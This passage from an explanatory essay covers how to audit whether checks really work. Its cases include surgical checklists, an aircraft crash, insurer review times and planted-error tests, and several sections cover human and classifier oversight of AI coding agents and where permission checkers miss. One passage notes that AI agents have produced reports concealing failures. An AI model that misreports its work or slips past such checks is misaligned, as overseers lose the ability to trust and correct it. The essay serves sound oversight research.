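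One partial remedy is to record what each intervention changed. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a specification for recording work that people and AI agents do together, has reviewers mark whether an edit preserved the original decision. In its example, an AI agent drafts a letter explaining an insurance decision, and the reviewer adds a missing detail about the policy but doesn't change the decision. An analyst can then spot a reviewer who often refines the wording but never replaces a decision. Because reviewers mark their own edits, someone else still has to read a sample of the cases to check whether the marks are accurate.

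## Comparing the record with what was done

Override and approval rates come from logs, and anyone who computes them has to assume that the logged checks took place. In the invented warehouse, a driver who fills in the whole week's sheets on Monday produces the same log as one who inspects the truck every morning. To tell them apart, someone needs a trace of the inspection that the drivers don't write themselves, such as video from a camera over the parking bay or notes from a supervisor who stands and watches. The comparison is then a subtraction:

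overstatement = recorded compliance − observed compliance

If every shift has a signed sheet but the camera shows a walk-round before only 60 percent of them, the sheets overstate the completion rate by 40 percentage points.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008, and most operating rooms now have to use it. The surgical team pauses for a sign-in before anesthesia, a time-out before the first incision and a sign-out before the patient leaves the room. At each pause, team members confirm items aloud, such as the patient's identity, known allergies or the sponge count.

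At a hospital in Adelaide, patients' notes showed 100 percent compliance with the surgical safety checklist. Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021) watched operations there and found 3.5 percent (*Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*). Compliance can refer to whole checklists or to single items, so a figure that low doesn't have to mean that teams ignored the checklist. A team that completes each of 28 items 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, will complete all 28 in about 5 percent of operations. Studies that count items give a better idea of how much is missing.

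The most detailed of these comparisons comes from Rigshospitalet, a large hospital in Copenhagen. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video and sound recordings of 45 gynecological operations with the patients' electronic records. The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items, which a nurse ticks off on a computer. The researchers counted an item as complete if someone in the room said it aloud at the right stage of the operation. By that standard the teams completed 47 percent of the items, while the nurses had ticked 89 percent.

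| Pause | Pause took place (record / video) | Items completed (record / video) | People present who stopped other tasks (video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 100% / 100% | 80% / 40% | 86% |
| Time-out | 100% / 100% | 95% / 47% | 77% |
| Sign-out | 93% / 80% | 92% / 57% | 66% |

A manager who checked only whether each pause took place would have found the record nearly accurate, though at least six operations had a sign-out in the record but not on the video.

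Nurses ticked five of the sign-in items in exactly the same 31 operations. On the video, teams mentioned one of the five, the risk of the patient inhaling stomach contents, in 30 of the 45 operations. They mentioned antibiotics in five operations, expected blood loss in two, and the display of scans and the check of the anesthesia machine in one each. The nurses probably ticked the five items as a block, since ticking each item as they heard it could hardly have produced identical records for all five.

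The inhalation risk was ticked in 31 operations and mentioned in 30, but Møller and colleagues report that the record and the video agreed in only 58 percent of operations. These figures imply that teams mentioned the risk in 21 of the 31 operations with a tick (68 percent) and in nine of the 14 without one (64 percent). The tick therefore carried almost no information about whether the team had discussed the risk. The record would have looked accurate if only the totals were compared, so the comparison has to be made case by case.

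Some of the gap between 89 and 47 percent comes from work that staff did but the researchers didn't credit. Staff had checked the anesthesia machine and the blood oxygen monitor, but usually without saying so, and the researchers credited only what they heard. In every operation the team counted sponges and instruments aloud, but often more than ten minutes before closing the wound. That was too early to qualify as part of the sign-out and could be too early to catch a sponge left behind afterward. It is harder to explain why nurses ticked team introductions in 43 operations when the video showed them at the time-out in only three.

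*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same gap in the time-outs for 212 endovascular procedures in Belgium, which surgeons perform from inside the blood vessels. Teams recorded 95.5 percent of the items as complete, but video showed that they had completed 46.8 percent. The patient's name was practically the only item for which the two figures agreed.

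More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out and less likely to complete it thoroughly. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the study, Turley and Brindle (2026) treat this as a leadership problem, since surgeons show the rest of the team how seriously to take the checklist. The cause could also be something that comes with experience, such as working with a familiar team. Either way, an organization that observes only junior staff would probably miss the largest gaps.

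The Danish and Belgian studies used the same commercial recording system, the OR Black Box, so a weakness in that method could affect both. But observers in the room have found similar gaps. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) covers 294 operations in five UK hospitals, where the checklist is mandatory and official audits showed high compliance. Teams attempted a time-out in 87.4 percent of operations and a sign-out in 8.8 percent. Meyer and Rowan predicted this kind of gap between official compliance and actual practice. Time-out rates ranged from 42 to 100 percent across hospitals, while the type of surgery made no significant difference.

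The person who ticks the boxes usually belongs to the team whose compliance is being checked. Turley and Brindle point out that this person may also be under outside pressure to report good figures. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anesthetists in Ontario for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* and found that staff often documented the checklist as complete when it wasn't. Managers generally question a form only when it is incomplete, whether or not the team did the checks.

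### Whether anyone was listening

Even an accurate count of spoken items doesn't show whether anyone heard them. Suppose the anesthetist is on the phone when the surgeon warns that the patient may bleed heavily. The item counts as completed, but nobody has ordered blood. Researchers therefore score engagement separately from completion. Møller and colleagues counted a person as engaged if they were paying attention and not doing something else, such as opening instruments, putting on gloves, using a phone or chatting.

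A pause can score high on engagement and low on completion. In Copenhagen, the sign-in had the highest engagement of the three pauses but the lowest share of completed items. This is partly because people came and went during the sign-in, so the researchers scored engagement only at the first item, the patient's identity. Across operations, they found a statistically significant link between engagement and completion only for the sign-out. With 45 operations, they could easily have missed a weaker link in the other two pauses.

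Rennie and colleagues used CheckPOINT, a tool with which observers rate teams from 1 to 7 on item completion, effective communication, attitude and engagement. Teams scored significantly lower on engagement than on the other three scales. Turley and Brindle report that, on the same scales, teams completed fewer items with an electronic checklist than with a paper one, but their communication, attitude and engagement did not differ significantly. A hospital that counted only completed items would have concluded that the electronic version made the whole exercise worse.

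Engagement scores depend more on the observer's judgment than counts do, because a nurse who is opening a packet may still be listening. The Belgian raters agreed well with each other but only moderately with their own earlier ratings. Neither score shows whether patients do better when a team completes the checklist and attends to it.

People tend to behave better when they know someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect), so observed compliance is more likely to be too high than too low. The records may therefore overstate compliance by more than these studies found. In Copenhagen, the recording system had been running for nearly a year before the study, so staff had had time to get used to it. But they knew they could be recorded, since they had consented to it and the hospital turned the system off whenever anyone refused.

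The effect matters more when an organization uses observation to measure improvement. Brown and colleagues report that compliance at the Adelaide hospital rose from 3.5 to 63 percent over five observed audits, after the hospital replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education campaign and coached staff. Those changes may well have worked, but staff could also have learned what the observers were looking for, and observed audits alone can't show how teams behaved on other days.

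### The crash at Bedford

On the night of May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and burned, killing all seven people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock on, which holds the rudder and other control surfaces still so that wind cannot damage them while the aircraft is parked. The manufacturer requires a flight-control check after the engines start, in which a pilot moves each control as far as it will go in both directions. This check can reveal that the lock is still on, but the Bedford crew did not do it, and the cockpit recording contains no mention of any checklist.

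The jet carried a device that stored the positions of its controls on a removable memory card. The card held data from 176 takeoffs over nine months, all by the same two pilots. They made a complete check before two takeoffs and a partial one before 16. The NTSB calculated that they did not make a complete check before 98 percent of the 175 takeoffs preceding the accident.

None of the paperwork held by the pilots' employer would have revealed this. The company's manual required crews to complete all checklists. It had passed voluntary safety audits in 2010 and 2012, and the second credited it with effective safety management. No flights took place during the 2012 audit, so the auditor relied on the company's written checklists and the pilots' annual simulator tests. The chief pilot, who was responsible for ensuring that crews followed procedures, was one of the two men in the cockpit. The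 company had no program for reading flight data, although anyone who checked one random takeoff from the card would almost certainly have found an incomplete check.

The NTSB acknowledged that watching a flight might not have revealed how often the crew skipped procedures. A contract pilot who had flown with the captain two or three times, several years earlier, told investigators that the captain made a complete check before every flight. The captain's habits may have changed since then, or he may have been more careful with a stranger beside him. The memory card was better evidence because it recorded every flight and the pilots had no reason to think about it.

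On each of the 175 earlier takeoffs, the elevators, which raise the nose, began to move normally as the jet gained speed, so a check for locked controls would have found nothing. The investigators thought this partly explained why the pilots skipped the check. Pilots who never see a check find a fault may come to regard it as unimportant and stop doing it, and two pilots who fly almost exclusively with each other have no newcomer to object. The investigators called this procedural drift, which resembles the drift Vaughan described at NASA. By the removal test, skipping the check made no difference for nine months, but doing it before the fatal takeoff would probably have saved seven lives.

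A mechanical safeguard failed in a similar way. With the gust lock on, a linkage was supposed to limit throttle movement to 6 degrees, too little for the jet to gain much speed. After the crash, investigators tested nine other G-IVs and found that the throttles could move 18 to 24 degrees. The manufacturer had shown compliance by reviewing engineering drawings, and neither it nor the regulator had tested the linkage on an aircraft.

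The NTSB then asked how common such omissions were, and the National Business Aviation Association, a trade body, analyzed flight data to find out. Its September 2016 report, *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff*, covers 143,756 flights from 2013 to 2015 by 379 aircraft of more than 30 types. Crews made only a partial check before 15.62 percent of flights and no valid check of any control surface before 2.03 percent, so 17.66 percent of flights did not comply.

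The Bedford crew was therefore far from typical, but the industry average could include other crews like it. If one crew in 50 never checked anything and the rest always did at least part of the check, the share of flights with no check would also be 2 percent. The association pooled data without identifying operators, so its totals can't show whether many crews forgot occasionally or a few never checked. The totals may also understate how often crews skipped all or part of the check, because only about 1 percent of business aircraft operators monitored flight data, and those operators were probably more careful than the rest. On the other hand, the project team noticed that manuals describe the procedure differently, which may explain some of the partial checks.

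News of the Bedford accident had a limited effect. Crews skipped the check entirely on 2.80 percent of flights before it and 1.47 percent afterward. The earlier average includes an unusually high 6.29 percent in January 2013, so some of the drop may be unrelated to the accident. The rate of skipped checks reached a low of 0.91 percent in October 2014 but was back at 2.03 percent by the end of 2015. The rate of partial checks did not change significantly. Total non-compliance averaged 17.66 percent until the NTSB released its final report in September 2015 and 17.58 percent in the three months after.

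An operator could find the problem by examining a small number of flights. If its crews were like the average in the study, a random sample of 20 takeoffs would have about a 98 percent chance of including at least one incomplete check.

### How long a review takes

When a check consists of reading something and approving it, there may be nothing for a camera to see. But software often records when a reviewer opened a case and when they decided it, which puts a limit on how much they can have read:

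share of the material read ≤ review time × reading speed ÷ length of the material

A 3,000-word application takes 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At that speed, someone who approves it after three minutes has read at most a quarter of it.

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed refusals so quickly that the assumed reading speed hardly matters. Laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, as a safety check against wrongful refusals. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a Cigna system called PXDX compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for it, and that doctors then signed the resulting refusals in batches. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 refusals over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.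 A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

Monthly totals would have exposed this even without time stamps. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. At one minute per claim, that would have taken more than 2,000 hours, about six times what a full-time employee works in two months. Cigna had the same figures from which reporters could tell that the review was empty. It used them to measure productivity, and sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared cases.

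Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the review took place after patients had received care. But a former executive who helped create the system told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

The times show that doctors could not have read the patients' files, but not how many of the refusals were wrong. The list may have been right about most of them. Appeals wouldn't show the number either, because Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. One patient, a physician, persisted, and an outside reviewer overturned the refusal of his $350 blood test seven months after he had taken it.

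Most cases are less extreme. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, 2025) examined how judges review applications for search warrants. The judges took a median of three minutes, though times differed substantially from judge to judge, and they opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds. They approved 93 percent on first submission and 98 percent eventually. According to a review of the study on the legal website Jotwell, the researchers combined digital time stamps with the text of the applications so they could account for length and complexity. They concluded that judges had probably not read many of the approved warrants carefully or in full.

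The warrants came from Utah, and KSL NewsRadio (2026) reports that members of the state's judiciary dispute these conclusions. A short review doesn't show that the judge should have refused the warrant, and some applications may follow a form the judge already knows. Still, the study shows more than an approval rate could, because even a careful judge can't read a long, unfamiliar application in under a minute.

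Review times can also reveal that reviews are getting worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on people who supervise AI agents, proposes two warning signs: reviews become shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and reviews take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. The paper offers no data on how well either sign detects a failing reviewer.

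Shorter reviews are ambiguous, because people also speed up as they learn. The lack of any response to complexity is harder to excuse. A simple way to measure it is to fit a line to a reviewer's past cases:

review time = a + b × size of the case

A reviewer spends some minimum time on any case, however small, and should spend more for each additional page or line of code. An expert may need little of either, but the added time per page or line should stay above zero. A skilled programmer might approve a ten-line change in 30 seconds and need ten minutes for 500 lines. If the 500 lines also take 30 seconds, skill is no longer a plausible explanation. Size is only a rough measure of difficulty, though, and a long document made of standard clauses may need little time.

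Some checks are quick and still work. *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process*, an observational study at one hospital, found that most surgical time-outs took less than a minute and that at least one person was distracted in 10.2 percent of them, but teams still stopped ten of the time-outs because of a safety concern. In Copenhagen, the median time-out lasted 42 seconds, long enough to say eight short items aloud. The time a check takes should be compared with the least time in which anyone could do it properly. One way to find that minimum is to have a careful reviewer work through a few typical cases.

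A long review, by contrast, is weak evidence of care. Some of the Copenhagen sign-ins lasted nearly 12 minutes, while people walked in and out and did other work. A reviewer at a computer can open a case and leave the desk. If managers set a minimum review time, reviewers can meet it by leaving the window open, and the time stamps will no longer distinguish careful reviews from careless ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this. They also warn that records of review times are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff instead of the check. They suggest also looking at whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher.

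They also recommend comparing an AI agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions. The summary has the same weakness as the nurse's ticks, because the agent that did the work also wrote it. Agents have produced reports that conceal failures, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Even an attentive reviewer who reads only plans and summaries can miss an action that appears only in the log. The comparison is reliable only if a separate system writes the log somewhere the agent cannot edit it.

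## Testing a check with planted errors

Video and time stamps can show that nobody did a check, or that a reviewer approved a case too fast to have read it. They can't show whether a check that someone did properly would catch a real fault. To find that out, an organization needs cases that it already knows to be unsafe. Planted errors supply them, and sensitivity, which nobody could compute from the warehouse's records, becomes a simple division:

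estimated sensitivity = planted errors caught ÷ planted errors presented

In the invented warehouse, a mechanic could unplug the horn on one truck before a shift and see whether the driver marks it on the sheet. If the mechanic does this on 20 mornings over several months and the drivers mark 16 of the horns, the estimated detection rate is 80 percent.

Choosing the fault takes the most thought. A dead horn is harmless in the parking bay, but drivers may test horns more reliably than brakes, so the 80 percent applies only to horns. The manager would learn more from soft brakes, but someone would have to stop any driver who missed them from setting off. A good set of faults resembles those that caused past accidents and near misses, and ranges from obvious to subtle. A careful reviewer should be able to recognize each one from the information the check provides.

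The reviewers must not know when a test is coming. In 2006, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security ran covert tests of access controls at several airports. According to Defense Daily, officials at the Transportation Security Administration, which is responsible for airport security, disclosed the test method and a description of one tester. Catches made after such a warning are weak evidence of how well a check works on an ordinary day.

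A planted error that reviewers miss must also do no harm. The safest way to ensure this is to make the case look real but give its approval no effect. The testers should also record how often the same reviewers reject safe cases, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

The test needs repeating, since staff leave, software changes and attention fades. Later rounds need new errors, or reviewers will learn to recognize the old ones. It also helps to decide beforehand what will happen if the check fails. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, suggests escalating the matter to someone more senior when a safeguard fails a retest, and stopping the system if nothing else would prevent the harm.

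### A dangerous command in a permission prompt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a planted-error test of people who supervise an AI agent. Claude Code, the company's AI agent, writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve or refuse many commands before running them. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, judges each proposed action and makes most of these decisions.

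Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

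The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures in the table follow from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
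| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These figures allow something close to a removal test. Where the testers were the only check, their review was weak, but removing it would have let 143 more dangerous commands through. With the classifier already in place, they would have caught six more commands, raising the total from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A human approval step behind this classifier would have been nearly ceremonial, at least for commands of this kind and reviewers no more attentive than these testers.

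The testers also did worse as sessions got longer, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect and then tires, so the simulation greatly overestimated how well reviewers do at the start. The commands probably didn't get harder to judge, because the classifier's block rate stayed flat. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If quick clickers reached their 50th prompt more often than careful readers did, some of the decline came from that difference rather than from fatigue.

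Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in real use. The company takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern routine commands. As in the warehouse, the approval rate can't show whether users are clicking by reflex. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users went from catching 13.6 percent of the dangerous prompts to catching all of them, the share of all prompts they refuse would rise only from 3 percent to about 3.1 percent.

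The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. They often disagree with the agent when they care about the question, so general deference to the machine is unlikely to explain the 97 percent. The rejections don't show that users review plans for safety, since a programmer can reject a plan because it is slow, ugly or aimed at the wrong problem.

### How far to trust the 13.6 percent

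The testers were paid to work in a disposable environment, not on their own code, so they had very little reason to read a command that would delete a database, unlike a programmer whose own database is at stake. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the 13.6 percent shouldn't be treated as a measurement of programmers at work.

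There is some evidence that programmers are careless about the same thing at work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than others. The survey relies on volunteers describing their own habits, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate, but it makes it less likely that only paid testers behave this way.

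Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study in the announcement that auto mode would become the default, and a low score for human review supported that decision. The choice of faults also favored the classifier, because the study used clearly dangerous commands and Anthropic built the classifier to block destructive and irreversible actions. The company does not state how many different commands it used. If it used only a few dozen, the classifier judged the same commands repeatedly, and its 1,053 verdicts would tell us much less than verdicts on 1,053 different commands.

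The announcement also compares real sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task, and an AI model graded the harm, so the comparison adds only a little support to the experiment's result.

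Human reviewers did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 60 percent of the overreaching actions and refused only about 6 percent of the actions the task required.

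Their catch rate depended heavily on the planted fault. Only four of the 34 refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 27 refused a public post announcing that the user was traveling. Planting only the phone call would have given a measured sensitivity of 12 percent, and planting only the post would have given 79 percent. Many people would welcome the phone call, so approving it is a different kind of mistake from approving a command that destroys data.

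In another group of 44 people, an AI model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, a sensitivity of 100 percent, but the participants approved 46 percent of them, which left a protection rate of 54 percent. Testing the model alone would have missed these approvals. Asking the participants would not have helped either, because participants reported high control in every version of the experiment, including one in which they let most of the unrequested actions through.

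### The same checker with different faults

How well an automated checker performs depends on the choice of fault at least as much as it does for people. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, reports a test of auto mode's classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17 percent of them, and it raised false alarms on 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The article describes auto mode as arguably a step backward for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

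In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) then tested three commercial agents independently, using software maintenance tasks with an answer key that listed which objects the agent was allowed to change. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions its agent proposed and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. Codex's checker approved 93 percent of out-of-scope actions, and Qwen Code's approved 80 percent.

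The tasks themselves caused much of this poor performance. A user might ask the agent to delete old files from a range of projects, while the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A careful human given the same information might have approved them too. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's checker missed 8 percent of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 2 percent of the permitted ones, down from 42 percent.

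| Faults given to Claude Code's checker | Share missed | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands | 11% of 1,053 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Real actions that went further than employees wanted | 17% of 52 | Anthropic, earlier version |
| Out-of-scope actions, limits not stated | 54% of 24 | Yang and colleagues |
| The same actions, limits stated | 8% of 24 | Yang and colleagues |

The checker changed between some of these tests, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Even so, saying it "catches 89 percent" means little without describing what it was catching. The last two rows show that a planted-error test can locate a problem outside the reviewer. An organization that saw only the 54 percent figure might have bought a stronger model. Yang and colleagues tried stronger models for all three products and found no real improvement, but adding one sentence about what the user allowed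 removed most of the misses.

A developer can also tune a checker to the faults in a test. To guard against this, Anthropic had an outside company, Apollo Research, keep some of its simulated attacks secret. Apollo first shared a set that Anthropic's classifier had missed. Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one would have missed, but missed about 2 percent of those that the old one would have caught. These new misses are a reason to retest old faults along with new ones after every change.

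### How many planted errors are enough

If reviewers catch a share p of n planted errors, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for their true sensitivity is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For the 143 of 1,053 testers, this gives 13.6 percent plus or minus 2.1 points, or 11.5 to 15.6 percent. The slightly more accurate Wilson interval is 11.6 to 15.8 percent. Sampling error is therefore small, and the doubts about the result concern the testers and the commands. Smaller tests are much less precise. For Claude Code's 13 misses among 24 out-of-scope actions, the Wilson interval is 35 to 72 percent.

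The simple formula breaks down when a check catches everything, because it then gives an interval of zero width. A different argument works better. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n planted errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, which is close to 3 ÷ n:

| Planted errors, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
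|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For 20 errors, the exact figure is 14 percent, so warehouse drivers who caught all 20 unplugged horns could still be missing about one in seven such faults.

Exposing a bad check takes far fewer tests than confirming a good one. If reviewers catch nine faults in ten, the chance that they will miss three or more out of five is less than 1 percent, so a manager who plants five errors and sees three get through has good reason to worry. The manager would learn little from seeing all five caught.

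All of this assumes that the tests are independent. If one tired reviewer is given twenty faults in one afternoon, the results mostly show how that reviewer performed that afternoon. Checkers built on language models can also give different verdicts on the same case. Yang and colleagues put the same 24 actions to Claude Code's checker on three occasions, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Repeating each case shows how stable the verdicts are, but running 24 faults three times doesn't provide 72 independent tests.

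An average catch rate also doesn't describe any one reviewer. With one planted error per person, a rate of about one in seven could mean either that a seventh of the testers read every prompt and the others read none, or that every tester read a seventh of the prompts. In the first case, the organization should find out who reads and give them the dangerous work. In the second, it should probably cut the number of prompts. To tell the two apart, it has to plant several errors per person over time.

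### A fictitious device before three ethics boards

Before researchers test a medical device on people, an ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, has to approve the plan. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested whether such boards could be fooled. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a device meant to help women heal after surgery. They kept parts of the research plan vague and made the device match several examples of "significant risk" in government guidance. They sent the plan to three commercial boards.

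One board asked for a consent form in simpler language and then approved the study by seven votes to none. It recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe" and needed no risk assessment. The application included a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the device for sale. Nobody on the board checked the claim, although a quick search of the FDA's public database would have turned up no such clearance.

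The other two boards asked so many questions that the investigators withdrew the plan. One wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the application. A member of the other later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

Sending the same plan to several boards was valuable because the two refusals show that a competent board could detect the fault. The approving board's records would have raised no concern, since it had held a full meeting, kept minutes, requested a change and taken a vote. An auditor checking for rubber-stamping might count requested changes, and would then have given the board credit for requesting a change to the consent form.

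The two stricter boards responded to the medical risk but, in this one trial, missed the false identity. None of the three boards questioned the invented researcher's qualifications or medical license.

The test can't show how common such approvals are. Even if the investigators had picked the three boards at random, one approval would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. They instead chose boards with less initial paperwork, which may have made an approval more likely.

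The investigators also tested the government's step. They registered a sham ethics board, named it as the reviewer for their sham device company, and applied to the Department of Health and Human Services for an "assurance". Researchers must have this declaration on file before they can receive federal research money. The department approved the application. Its officials told the GAO that they did not check whether applications were factual, and that the process was not a meaningful protection against manipulation. They had three employees to handle about 600 registrations and applications a month, but said closer evaluation wouldn't be worthwhile even with more resources. They expected the later funding process to expose false claims.

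The department did not expect its check to stop manipulation, but a representative of one of the boards that rejected the device said that the assurance number had made the company look more credible.

Coast IRB, the board that had approved the device, closed after failing to catch one planted error. Koustas (2009), in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*, reports that the FDA found five violations in the board's handling of the fake study. Major customers left, and the closure affected about 300 ongoing studies. Organizations that expect this kind of consequence will have a strong incentive to avoid being tested, or to find out when a test is coming. A program that tests regularly and treats a single miss as a reason to look closer may learn more over the years.

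### Airport screening and rare targets

Airport security has long used planted errors. In covert tests, government inspectors try to carry imitation weapons or explosives through a checkpoint. *TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security* (Inserra, 2015) repeats an ABC News report that screeners failed to stop the inspectors in 67 of 70 attempts. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reports that checkpoints failed more than half the time. When Kerley and Cook asked their source whether the failure rate was 80 percent, the source answered, "You are in the ballpark."

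Fortune (2017) called this an improvement on the 95 percent failure rate of two years earlier. That may be right, but the official results are classified and the figures come from leaks. If the second group of inspectors carried items that were easier to find, the rate would have dropped without any change in the screeners. The TSA also found deficiencies in its own covert testing process in 2015, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*.

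A covert test covers the whole checkpoint, so a failure doesn't show which part went wrong. The scanner may not have displayed the item, the procedure may not have called for a search, or the screener may have overlooked what was on the screen. After another round of tests at eight airports, the inspector general blamed all three, according to The Washington Times (2015).

Threat image projection tests the screener separately from the scanner. Software inserts a stored picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software displays a message that the weapon was a test image. If the screener lets the bag pass, the software records a miss. Nobody has to smuggle anything, and the software can test every screener many times. The method measures only how well screeners spot the stored pictures, and it can't reveal that a scanner fails to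 show certain objects.

The projected images also make weapons less rare, and people miss rare things more often. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in 100 did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared in a similar task if people could correct their last answer. This suggests that some of the misses come from answering "no" too quickly out of habit.

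Yan's participants may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers partly because their prompts contained faults more often. Seven of their 18 prompts contained something to object to, while each of Anthropic's testers had one planted command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. The faults and the participants also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The rare-target effect can also distort tests that use planted errors. A manager who plants 20 faults in a week makes faults common that week, and reviewers may catch a larger share of them than usual. The test then overstates everyday sensitivity. One solution is to plant errors so rarely that they hardly change how common faults are, and accept that an estimate will take months. The other is to keep planting them indefinitely, as airports do. The extra alertness is then part of how the check normally works for as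 long as the planting continues.

Test results are useful only if the people in charge respond to them. The inspector general later ran another classified series of covert tests. Investigators raised serious concerns about screening and questioned a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on. Five months later the TSA had still not responded, according to internal communications described in CBS News' *A security warning, buried*.

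### Whether a refusal stops the action

A software gate can display "denied" while the action goes ahead, so a test must check both that the gate refuses the request and that the action doesn't happen. The tester requests something the gate must refuse, in a copy of the system where it can do no damage, and then inspects the target. If the request was to delete a file, the tester checks whether the file still exists, regardless of the gate's message.

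*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* applies this test to every outcome a gate can produce, including cancellations and timeouts. A rejection should leave everything unchanged. If an edit changes what the action would do, the gate should require approval again. The tester also removes each component the gate depends on, one at a time. These tests should run in an isolated environment, because a gate that fails a test in a live system causes a real incident.

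Removing components matters because a gate can stop working without any visible sign. Stephanie Jarmak, who did that work, had built a rule into one of her own systems that blocked code changes until someone had reproduced the bug. The rule relied on a separate program file. When that file was missing, the rule stayed installed but blocked nothing, which engineers call failing open. An inventory of safeguards would have listed the rule as present, and only an attempt to make a forbidden change would have revealed the failure.

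The opposite design, failing closed, blocks the action whenever the checker gives no answer. This is safer, but it can produce a misleadingly good result in a test that plants only bad actions. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual checking model with a stronger one, misses fell from 10 to 1 of the 24 out-of-scope actions. They fell because the stronger model declined to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the checker's second, more careful stage, and the product treated each missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

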